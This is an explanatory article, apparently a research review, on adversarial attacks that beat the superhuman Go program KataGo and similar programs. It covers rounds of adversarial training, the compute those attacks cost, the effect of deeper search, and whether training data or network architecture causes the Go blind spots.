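The cyclic adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The team put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It chose moves by predicting that people would play like KataGo, which may have lost it some games, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play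 would have helped much.

People can learn the cyclic attack. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine used it without computer help against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on KGS, and won 14 of 15 games. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, the attack captured the ring even in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another superhuman program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

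The adversary won some games against programs it had never trained on: 8 of 132 (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. It again predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against these programs.

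### Objections

Some Go players did not accept the pass attack as a real exploit, because KataGo loses only under a computer scoring rule. Under the scoring people normally use, the adversary's weak stones would come off the board and KataGo would win easily. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained to win under this version of the rules at least as often as under any other. The network also receives the rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off the options that make it play more like a human.

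Still, the pass attack shows little about KataGo's skill at Go as people play it. Wang told early critics that the team was working on an attack that did not depend on technicalities. The cyclic attack does not depend on them, because it wins by capturing stones, which counts under any scoring rule.

Another objection concerned how much trial and error the attack required. In a LessWrong discussion that included David Wu, KataGo's creator, one commenter compared the method to playing millions of games against a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen to find a line that beats him. The commenter doubted that someone who then won with that line could really claim to have beaten Carlsen.

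This is a good reason not to judge KataGo's ordinary strength by the result. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who plays it normally, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used these exploits before, despite the program's years of public use. But exploitability depends on how a program does against the opponent best suited to beat it, however unusual that opponent is. An attacker also needs to find the flaw only once, and Pelrine used what the adversary had found without any further training compute. Unlike Carlsen, who could prepare a better answer after losing to a surprise, a fixed program will keep making the same mistake until its developers change it.

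Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw, despite the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The same commenter had argued from those rates that the flaw was mostly KataGo's, but withdrew the argument after the researchers replied that the wins against both programs came from the same cyclic attack. Wu had also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with cyclic groups, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, reports that cyclic attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

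An experienced Go player in the LessWrong discussion of Gleave, McLean and colleagues' article explains why the adversary did so much worse against other programs. It had learned specific sequences that worked against KataGo. Another program may choose a different move among several that look equally good, and so disrupt the attack without detecting any danger. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often makes mistakes that KataGo fails to exploit but another program might. People who use the attack usually remove these chances to recover once they are winning, so their version should work better against other programs.

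The low transfer rate is therefore better evidence that this adversary specialised in KataGo than that other programs are hard to exploit. An adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win far more often, though Wang and colleagues did not train one.

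## Adversarial training in Go: what it fixed and what attacks then cost

Training KataGo on the cyclic attack stopped the original adversary from winning, but new adversaries soon found other cyclic positions that KataGo misjudged. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and a much more intensive one of their own, and beat both. Training their new adversaries took between 5% and 26% as much compute as training the victims.

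### KataGo's own training

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training the program against the cyclic attack in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides from there, so the network could learn what happens to a ring of stones that runs out of liberties. Online players found other kinds of cyclic position, and as Wu added these, the share of games starting this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

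KataGo's developers had fixed another weakness in the same way. Early versions misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening, until the developers added positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues later trained their own Go program without those positions. It lost to a professional who played the Flying Dagger, then won a second game in which the professional agreed to avoid the sequence.

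The cyclic weakness was harder to remove. After several hundred million training steps, the original adversary's win rate dropped sharply, and eventually KataGo never lost to it. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against KataGo's May 2023 network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, contrasts this with the pass attack, which had been easy to stop.

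Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training. To attack the December network, they trained Wang and colleagues' retrained adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days. They called the result the continuous adversary because they kept updating its opponent to KataGo's latest version. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It built nearly the same formation inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer formations that worked.

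In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. It fell faster than the original adversary's had, which might mean that KataGo had begun to learn something more general about rings.

Tseng and colleagues started again from the same retrained adversary and needed only 293 GPU-days to produce the "big adversary", whose rings are longer and larger. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and more than half at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped the run to save compute.

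Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten several programs with the original attack, also tried the new attacks without computer help. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits by copying the continuous adversary. When he copied the big adversary, he beat the same network on his third attempt, with the network at 4,096 visits. The difficulty of beating the network therefore depended heavily on which flaw the attacker knew about.

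### The gift attack

To find more varied attacks, Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint of the original one, saved before it had learned to exploit rings. This "gift adversary" exploited a different kind of flaw. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when the network searched with 512 visits, well above the number needed for superhuman play. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training the network.

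The attack relies on superko, a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones, and KataGo then needs to capture one back. Superko forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. In one sample game in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the first hundred or so moves look normal and KataGo takes an early lead.

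KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves those rules forbid. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised. The superko rule hardly ever affects which move is right, and the same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

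Wu also checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the gift positions too, so training against cyclic attacks had not created this weakness. The big adversary also beats older networks it never trained against. The new adversaries were mostly finding old weaknesses, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial training only replaces old weaknesses with new ones. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the gift adversary lost all of its roughly 200 games against the May 2024 network.

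### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If every fix holds and the gaps are old ones, then repeating the process might eventually use them up. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. The victim trains until its win rate stops improving. It plays 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
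2. The adversary trains against a fixed copy of the new victim, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its compute for the round.

The victim therefore met the attack in almost one game in five, compared with one in several hundred in KataGo's own training. It also played against the adversary, so nobody had to write positions by hand. The researchers kept most of the games as self-play because networks trained on too little self-play data often became much worse at ordinary Go in preliminary tests. The final victim, v9, lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman.

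Every victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though rarely 100%. Later victims also kept beating the earlier adversaries, so training did not cycle as careless self-play can. It helped that their training data still included games from every previous round.

The ninth adversary, a9, then trained against v9 and won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Even at 65,536 visits it won 42%.

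The adversary a9 also beat the victims from rounds five, six and eight at 4,096 visits, although the adversaries from those rounds had done badly. A developer who stopped after round eight could easily have concluded that the victim was secure. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

Since a9 was the last in a long series of adversaries trained against earlier versions of v9, the researchers also tested attackers without that advantage. The "atari adversary" leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary, trained only against v9, and beat v9 in 81% of games at 512 visits. It gets v9 to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. This shape is normally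 very safe, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the other side can still connect. After surrounding the ring, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. V9 could save the ring by capturing one of the adversary's loose stones. Instead it connects the joint, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures everything.

Another outside attacker, the "stalling adversary", passes for its first few moves, then builds a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, but neither outside attacker won more than 5% at 4,096 visits.

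### What the attacks cost

The table shows the best result against each defended network at 4,096 visits. Each adversary's training figure includes the training of all the earlier adversaries it continued from.

| Defended network | New adversary | Win rate | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained original | 47% | 3,378 | 13% |
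| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
| v9 | a9 | 59% | 7,337 | 26% |

Before any of this adversarial training, the original adversary had won 97% of games after 2,223 GPU-days, or 10% of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues put the share at 14%, but they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute. The attackers that worked well only at lower visit counts took smaller shares, with 5% for the atari adversary, 6% for the gift adversary and 9% for the stalling adversary.

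Training against a known attack took far less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In round four, the victim trained for 8 GPU-days and the adversary for 1,195, though the researchers later thought 420 of the adversary's GPU-days were unnecessary. Without those, the adversaries would still have used about 17 times as much compute as the victims.

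KataGo's own defence also took little compute. The program trained for about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If around 0.3% of its games started from cyclic positions, those games took about 55 GPU-days.

The difference likely arises because the victim already plays superb Go and only has to learn to counter one attack, which it sees in every game. The adversary has to discover an attack that works, and its training compute must also cover the victim's search in every game.

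This may not favour the defender, because a developer who wants to fix weaknesses before anybody exploits them has to find the attacks first. In the nine rounds, finding them took 95% of the compute.

### Whether the debt is shrinking

On the shrinking-debt view, attacks should take a growing share of the victim's training compute, and some of these results fit that prediction. Against the 2022 network, the original adversary was already winning about 65% of games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days, or 3.5% of KataGo's training compute by the newer estimate. Against the May 2024 network, the big adversary won 75% of games after 3,671 GPU-days in total, or 9% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary's compute had grown almost fivefold, while KataGo's had not quite doubled.

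However, the big adversary's total includes nearly 1,500 GPU-days that the original adversary spent on training after it had reached 65%. An attacker who already had the retrained adversary needed only the final 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's training compute. The share also didn't rise steadily as KataGo trained further. It went from 13% to 13% to 9%, with a higher win rate each time. The three adversaries differed in starting point and luck, so they don't establish a trend. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous adversary trained slowly because it settled on an attack that was hard to improve.

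The 26% for v9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' method of calculation inflates it. They counted the compute used to find the earlier attacks as part of v9's training, which is reasonable, since v9 depended on those attacks. But a9 continued from the same adversaries, so 6,332 GPU-days appear in both totals. The last stage of a9's training took 1,005 GPU-days.

The outside attackers are a better test of v9's training. At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, which is less compute than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended network. The nine rounds therefore did not increase the compute needed to attack v9 at that level of search. At 4,096 visits they seem to have increased it a lot, since the atari adversary's win rate had levelled off at 4% after 1,401 GPU-days. But a stalled attack can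 recover, as the original adversary's did, and a9 had already beaten v9 at high visits.

After adversarial training, beating a strong Go program took more compute, perhaps several times more when the program searched deeply. That is progress, but much less than in limit hold'em, where exploitability fell by a factor of hundreds. None of these Go programs passed even a much easier test that Tseng and colleagues call human robustness, which requires a program not to lose through blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. An amateur can usually counter the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

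### Why new cyclic attacks keep appearing

To people, all of these attacks are one trick, and someone who knows how to stop one of them can almost certainly stop the rest. Wu explains why the same is not true of KataGo. Cyclic positions differ in many ways that affect the correct move, including:

- how large the ring is, and how solidly its stones connect
- whether it has an eye, and how big the eye is
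- whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided
- how many liberties each group has
- whether there are ko fights
- whether the ring is racing to capture another group before that group captures it
- whether there is another ring inside it

These features can combine in an enormous number of ways. Once an adversary finds a combination that wins, it gets the best results by repeating it, so it has no reason to explore others. Which combination it finds depends largely on chance, so Wu puts little weight on the particular form of each attack.

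Ordinary races between groups are as varied as rings, and some are too hard even for professionals who have studied them for a lifetime. But these races are common in self-play, so the network learns to handle most of them. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from other races does not carry over well enough to make up for that.

The nine adversaries of the iterated experiment fit this account. The first put a small living group inside the ring, and the second put a very large one there. The fourth to sixth claimed territory and let the victim invade it, which cut off a small group and closed the ring around it. The seventh and eighth relied on ko fights. The ninth began with ko fights, then switched to a small diamond of stones.

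If the number of cyclic situations is finite, enough training will eventually cover them all. Whether adversarial training can do this in practice depends on how much training on one situation helps with similar ones. If it didn't help at all, and eight features mattered with three possible values each, there would be 6,561 combinations to cover separately. An adversary in the nine rounds took 568 GPU-days on average, so finding an attack for each combination would take about 3.7 million GPU-days, or 90 times the compute that went into the May 2024 network. This estimate is far too high, because training does carry over between similar situations.

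Tseng and colleagues propose two main approaches. One is to reduce the compute needed to find attacks, so that developers can train against many more of them. For this they suggest latent adversarial training, in which the attack alters values inside the network and does not have to reach a real position through legal moves. The other is to make the victim learn more from each attack. Wu's account suggests that this second approach matters more, since no realistic number of attacks will include every kind of ring.

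They also mention training methods that might find such weaknesses automatically, such as PSRO, which trains against a growing population of opponents, and DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, which aims for an approximate Nash equilibrium. Nobody has yet shown that either would find the cyclic attack in Go. Finally, a developer could keep updating the program while attackers are probing it. This would leave the underlying flaws in place, but attackers could no longer practise for months against an unchanging opponent.

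### KataGo's opponents in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which let him start with two stones on the board. Shin had never won at that handicap in practice, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards with 20 seconds per move, and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours per game.

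Shin lost the first game after a small mistake on move 90. For the second, he chose the Flying Dagger, the opening that early versions of KataGo had misplayed. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose it because the sequence fills a large part of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. He then played a precise endgame and won by 4.5 points. The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reports in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* that Shin won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves.

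Shin appears to have won by protecting his lead with ordinary good play. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't account for Pelrine's earlier wins with the cyclic attack, without a handicap.

The match is almost no evidence about exploitability. Two stones are worth about 17 points, so a perfect player with that head start would almost certainly win. By losing, KataGo did no worse than a perfect player would have done in its place against a perfect opponent. The match does suggest that the best human is only about two stones weaker than KataGo at 20 seconds per move.

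On a livestream in August 2026, Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said that people had found a weakness in the best Go programs and could now beat them. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his explanation that the player deliberately makes foolish, messy moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses. Ke said that this works even when the program starts with nine extra stones.

This was a statement, not a test, and Ke may have been describing older results rather than current programs. Ke said that researchers had first beaten strong programs with a very weak one, and that people then found they could do the same. That matches the work of Wang and colleagues, and Pelrine had already won a game after giving a program nine stones.

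Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well an adversary does against KataGo's current networks. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. They did not attack a larger design released that month because adapting their software would have taken too much work. The KataGo training site lists a still larger network from April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a new transformer-based design from around the end of July. The training site rates its networks only by their games against one another, which would not reveal a weakness they all share.

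## Whether more search during play removes the exploits

More search during play weakens every known attack on KataGo and stops several of them. But some cyclic attacks still won between 27% and 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to be superhuman. Enough search would in theory find the answer to any attack in Go, but the amount needed can be far more than anyone could run, because the search is guided by the same network whose mistakes the attack exploits.

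### How the search chooses what to examine

KataGo's method is called Monte Carlo tree search. Each visit follows a line of moves to a new position, and Wang and colleagues give the rule for choosing each move along the way. On the program's own turns, the search follows the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = Q(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Q(c) is the average value of all the positions examined so far after move c. P(c) is the prior, the probability the network's policy output assigns to c. n(c) is the number of times the search has tried c, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The constant α sets how much weight goes to exploring. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same rule with the values reversed, so it follows good moves for the opponent.

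Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 64 visits from some position. Sixty went to a move with an average value of 0.60 and a prior of 0.7, which scores 0.60 + 0.7 × 8/61 = 0.69. The other four went to a move with an average value of 0.50 and a prior of 0.3, which scores 0.50 + 0.3 × 8/5 = 0.98. The next visit goes to the second move, despite its lower average value, because it has had few visits relative to its prior.

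The search has no average value for a move it has never tried, so KataGo uses the average value of the position the move would be played from, minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the total prior probability of the moves already tried from that position.

### Why enough search would find every refutation

In a finite game without hidden information, this procedure approaches perfect play as the number of visits grows, if every legal move has a prior above zero. While the search doesn't visit a move, n(c) stays the same and √N keeps growing, so the move's score eventually exceeds all the others. The search therefore keeps returning to every move and eventually reaches the end of every possible line.

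At the end of a game, the search uses the actual result, so the network's errors don't affect it. One move earlier, most visits go to the best move. A move that is worse by g gets only about αP√N/g of the N visits, a share that shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the average value of the position approaches its true value. The same argument applies to each earlier move, back to the current position.

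This argument gives no useful limit on how long the process takes. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) discusses a proof that, in one-player problems, the expected error of a modified search shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulated lines. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many lines. Chang also points out that, in the worst case, the time and memory this kind of search needs can depend on the total number of possible positions.

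*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* gives a worst-case example for an older selection rule that doesn't use a network. Only one line leads to the full reward of 1. Leaving that line at the first move guarantees a reward of (D − 1)/D, where D is the depth of the tree, while a mistake at the last move earns nothing. The search therefore keeps choosing the safe alternative, and the time it takes to settle on the best line grows at least as fast as exp(exp(D)) in one version of the rule and even faster in the usual one.

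That tree was designed to be difficult to search, but *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) finds a milder form of the problem in artificial two-player games where winning takes several correct decisions at different depths. Search time grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the later decision. With several such decisions, the total time was close to the sum of the times needed to get from each one to the next.

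A good network spares the search most of the work of reading out moves, because it rates a lost position as lost long before the game ends. KataGo's network often fails to do this in cyclic positions, so the search has to find the loss by reading out the moves.

### A refutation that gets too few visits

Suppose KataGo is considering a move that will lose a ring of stones. The adversary has two replies, an ordinary one with a prior of 0.999 and the refutation with a prior of 0.001. The network estimates the adversary's chance of winning at 2% after either reply. As before, α is 1.

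With equal values, only the second part of the formula matters. The search tries the refutation when 0.001/(1 + 0) exceeds 0.999/(1 + n), where n is the number of visits to the ordinary reply. This first happens after 999 visits. (KataGo's penalty for untried moves would delay it further, to about 12,000 visits if the penalty were 0.1.)

The search's next steps depend on how the network evaluates the position after the refutation. If it correctly gives the adversary a 95% chance of winning, almost every later visit follows the refutation, and KataGo's estimate of its own chances after the losing move falls from 98% to below 90% after about 95 more visits. If another move is worth 90%, the search then begins to prefer it.

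If the network still gives the adversary only a 2% chance of winning, the refutation keeps getting about one visit in 1,000, or four of the first 4,096. If the danger becomes clear only after the adversary's next move, and that move also has a prior of 0.001, the search needs about a million visits to examine it once. Each further move with a prior that low multiplies the number of visits needed by 1,000.

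Finding the refutation may not be enough either, because a program that plays its most-visited move can keep choosing a bad move for a while after its estimate of that move's value has fallen. The program that Timbers and colleagues attacked passed and lost for this reason. In match play, KataGo instead compares cautious estimates of each move's value by default, which should reduce the delay.

### Win rates as visits increase

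The pass attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits, but the cyclic attacks kept working at much higher visit counts. The table compares each adversary's win rate at two levels of search. The last column gives the factor by which the program's odds of winning (its wins divided by its losses) rose, on average, each time its visits doubled.

| Adversary | Program attacked | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Rise in program's odds per doubling |
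|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | KataGo, 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 1.3 |
| Retrained original | KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 1.4 |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 1.5 |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 1.2 |
| a9 | v9 | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 1.2 |
| Atari | v9 | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 4.7 |
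| Stalling | v9 | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 5.8 |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that an earlier KataGo network gains about 834 rating points when its search increases from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, so each doubling of visits multiplies its odds of winning against an ordinary opponent by about 2.3. Extra search therefore helps much less against the first five adversaries than in normal play. It helps more against the last two, even though they were tested at lower visit counts, where each doubling is worth somewhat more in normal play.

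Tseng and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the adversaries with a copy of the victim limited to 512 visits. The victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copy, but they overcame the atari and gift adversaries fairly efficiently. The team also trained a Go program with a different network design, and a cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

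The result at ten million visits is less precise than the others. It comes from 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 83%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish the games in a reasonable time, which makes it weaker than a single thread with the same number of visits. But KataGo lost by wide margins in the six games at this setting shown on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the smallest being 89.5 points.

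If the original adversary's win rate kept falling at the same pace, bringing it below 1% would take about 24 more doublings of the number of visits. Ten million visits already take over an hour per move, so each move would then take more than a thousand years. The win rate could fall faster once the search reliably reaches the critical moves, as seems to happen with the atari attack, but the results up to ten million visits show no sign of this. For comparison, ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, used about 80,000 visits when it played professionals.

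The adversaries do not win by searching more than their victims. Wang and colleagues found that the original adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more visits did not help. The gift, atari and stalling adversaries used 600 visits against victims with 512, but they still won 13–29% of games without any search and 55–91% with 64 visits.

More search increases the compute needed to develop an attack, since the attacker has to run the victim's search in every training game. For the atari adversary, learning to beat a victim with 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute as learning to beat one with 256. But attackers can sometimes avoid this by training against victims that search less. The continuous, big and a9 adversaries trained in their final stages against victims with at most 512 visits, yet still won many games against victims with 128 times as many.

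### Why the gift attack yields to search sooner

The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024. The mistake takes only two or three moves, from KataGo's gift of two stones to the recapture that superko forbids, so a modest search around those stones reveals it.

The attack therefore works only if KataGo searches the area enough to find the gift attractive, but not another couple of moves further. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo is likely to play those instead. If there are none, it will predict that the adversary will keep playing in the same area, and its search is more likely to discover the problem. Pelrine, playing without computer help, could make the attack work against KataGo with one visit, but failed repeatedly against 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the trained adversary can balance these conditions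 more precisely than a person can, up to a point.

In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. The attack works better the less KataGo searches around the ring, so the adversary only has to keep the search from finding the danger. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which the stalling adversary's victim could still have saved its ring on move 232. The victim played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the ring on move 341. Earlier in the game, the adversary had built long groups near the edge, which left many small but useful moves to play. These moves may have drawn the victim's search away from the ring.

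Pelrine found another way to hide the danger when he copied the continuous adversary. His final threat against the ring was also a natural move for a different purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to examine the move's effect on the ring. He won that game against KataGo with 512 visits, and KataGo chose the same losing reply when given 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think people could set up such double threats against even deeper searches.

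Depth does not explain all the results. The stalling attack fails at 4,096 visits even though its captures can come long after the mistake. In the atari game that *Iterated adversarial training* describes, the victim searched with 512 visits and still made its fatal move on move 222, then lost the ring on move 223. Tseng and colleagues considered whether adversaries do better against deep search if they have had more training, or if they started from an adversary that could already beat it. The stalling adversary doesn't fit the second explanation, because it started from the original cyclic adversary and still fails at 4,096 visits.

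More search can also correct the evaluation of a ring. Tseng and colleagues constructed a cyclic position on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, their program gave White an 80% chance of winning on average, but with 2,048 visits it gave White 6.5%.

### Positions altered by one or two stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for individual positions that Go programs misplay. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that did not change who was winning. They checked whether the program switched from a good move to one that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. A stronger version of KataGo, using 800 visits and given the best move from the original position as a hint, judged the positions and moves.

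The table shows how often they found at least one such position in a game, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. One visit means no search.

| KataGo's visits | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A very small search did not help, but 50 visits helped considerably. In one position, KataGo moved to save four of its own stones when it could have captured a large group. After 50 visits it still had not found the capture because, as in the numerical example above, the prior for that move was too small.

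The remaining mistakes were also subtler. When shown the better move, amateur players recognised every mistake the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search.

Many of the attacks worked because the network relied too heavily on the most recent move. Lan and colleagues averaged its output over two orderings of the same moves. Without search, this cut the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. It protected KataGo better than 25 visits of search did, and required only about one extra evaluation.

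These results show that the network makes errors, but not that an opponent can exploit them. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the added stones imply that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a game into these positions. They also measured success rates only up to 50 visits, while the cyclic attacks still worked at far higher visit counts.

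### Very heavy search on a small board

Search can cover much more of the important play on small boards. When Tseng and colleagues gave the victims 512 visits, the gift adversary and a9 needed boards of at least 11×11 to win with their usual attacks, and the atari adversary needed at least 15×15. KataGo's lead developer considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, although without a rigorous proof.

KataGo's opening books for the 9×9 board, which store evaluations for millions of positions, show the effect of searching for much longer than a game allows. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the latest version is about 70% larger than the 2024 version. Most opening lines that the older books rated as draws are still rated as draws. The estimated win rates for moves that already looked inferior have mostly moved closer to 0% or 100%.

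Some evaluations changed a lot, many of them for moves that had looked close to a draw but slightly worse than the best alternative. One move instead improved and now looks like a possible draw, though its estimated score suggests it might still lose. Some evaluations flipped from winning to losing, but only in positions fairly deep in the book. The extra search is not known to have refuted any major opening line.

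This is roughly what the convergence argument predicts. The most important lines settle first, and the remaining errors lie further from them. Stable main lines don't make a program unexploitable, though, because an opponent could still try to steer one that relied on the older book towards a flipped position. 9×9 is also the easy case, since a 19×19 board has more than four times as many points.

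### Games with hidden information

The convergence argument does not apply to games with hidden information. A common method in card games is to sample possible arrangements of the hidden cards, search each one as if all the cards were visible, and average the results. More search of this kind may never lead to perfect play.

One reason is a defect called strategy fusion. Suppose a player can take 0.6 points or guess a hidden coin toss for 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average, so the player should take the 0.6. But in each sampled world, the coin's result is visible to the search, so it always selects the correct guess and values guessing at 1. Sampling a million worlds gives the same wrong value. An opponent who could keep offering this choice would gain 0.1 points each time.

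The other defect, non-locality, arises because a position's value can depend on what the opponent could have done earlier. An opponent with a very strong hand might have played differently earlier, so hands that fit the visible cards are not all equally likely.

Sound methods, such as the one DeepStack uses for poker, avoid these problems by tracking the probability of every hand a player could hold. Hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands. Legends of Code and Magic, the digital card game in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, has about 2^101 possible hidden arrangements at the start of a battle, too many to list.

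This September 2026 study used sampled worlds anyway. Its agent generates plans for a whole turn, tries each in a sample of worlds, simulates one turn of replies and uses a neural network to evaluate the result. The study found that the two defects should matter less in this game than in many others, because players reveal their cards quickly and different sampled worlds usually lead to the same winner. Search raised the agent's win rate against the reigning champion, ByteRL, which does not search, from 26.8% to 51.35%.

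The study then trained an attacker against each agent. The attacker won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against an agent that searched 16 sampled worlds. The study describes the two agents as closely matched, but the search agent's 50.5% win rate against ByteRL came from a version that searched 64 worlds and did not know its opponent's deck, whereas the attacker faced a version that searched 16 worlds and did know it.

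Even unsound search can therefore accompany lower exploitability, but the study does not establish that search was the cause. ByteRL also used a different network, and nobody attacked the searching agent's network without search. More search did not help. The attacker won 69.3% of games against a version that searched 64 worlds, 7 percentage points more than against the one that searched 16, though with only one training run per agent, that difference could be chance. The version that beat ByteRL under competition time limits searched up to 384 worlds, but the study did not measure its exploitability.

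## Network architecture or training data: where the Go blind spots come from

Training data explains the cyclic weakness better than network architecture does. Large rings of stones are so rare in training games that a network can play superbly with a rule that fails on them. Many people first blamed convolutional networks, which KataGo and similar programs used, but a program with a different architecture has the weakness too. Architecture still seems to affect how badly the rule fails.

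The cause of the weakness affects whether more compute can remove it. A redesign could fix a flaw in the network architecture without extra compute. If the training games are at fault, more games of the same kind will help only slowly.

The early attacks could not show whether the blind spots came from the network architecture or the training data. As far as anyone knows, every superhuman program that lost to the cyclic attack had a convolutional network and had also learned through self-play.

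### A shortcut that fails on rings

Each layer of a convolutional network computes new values for every point on the board from the old values at that point and its neighbours, usually a 3×3 square called the kernel. Information therefore moves one point per layer. The KataGo network of 2022 had 40 blocks. With the usual two convolutional layers per block, information could travel 80 points, more than four times the width of the board, so distance alone is not the obstacle. But a network built this way may most easily learn rules that pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

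David Wu, KataGo's creator, describes one such rule in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, but warns that he is oversimplifying. The network starts somewhere on a group and follows the stones in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. If the total is high enough, it treats the group as safe. A large ring has no ends, so the network keeps going round and counts the same liberties two, three or four times.

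Suppose a ring with six liberties is racing to capture a surrounding group with nine. Each side fills one liberty per turn, so the ring loses. A network that counts around the ring twice gets twelve liberties and predicts that the ring will win.

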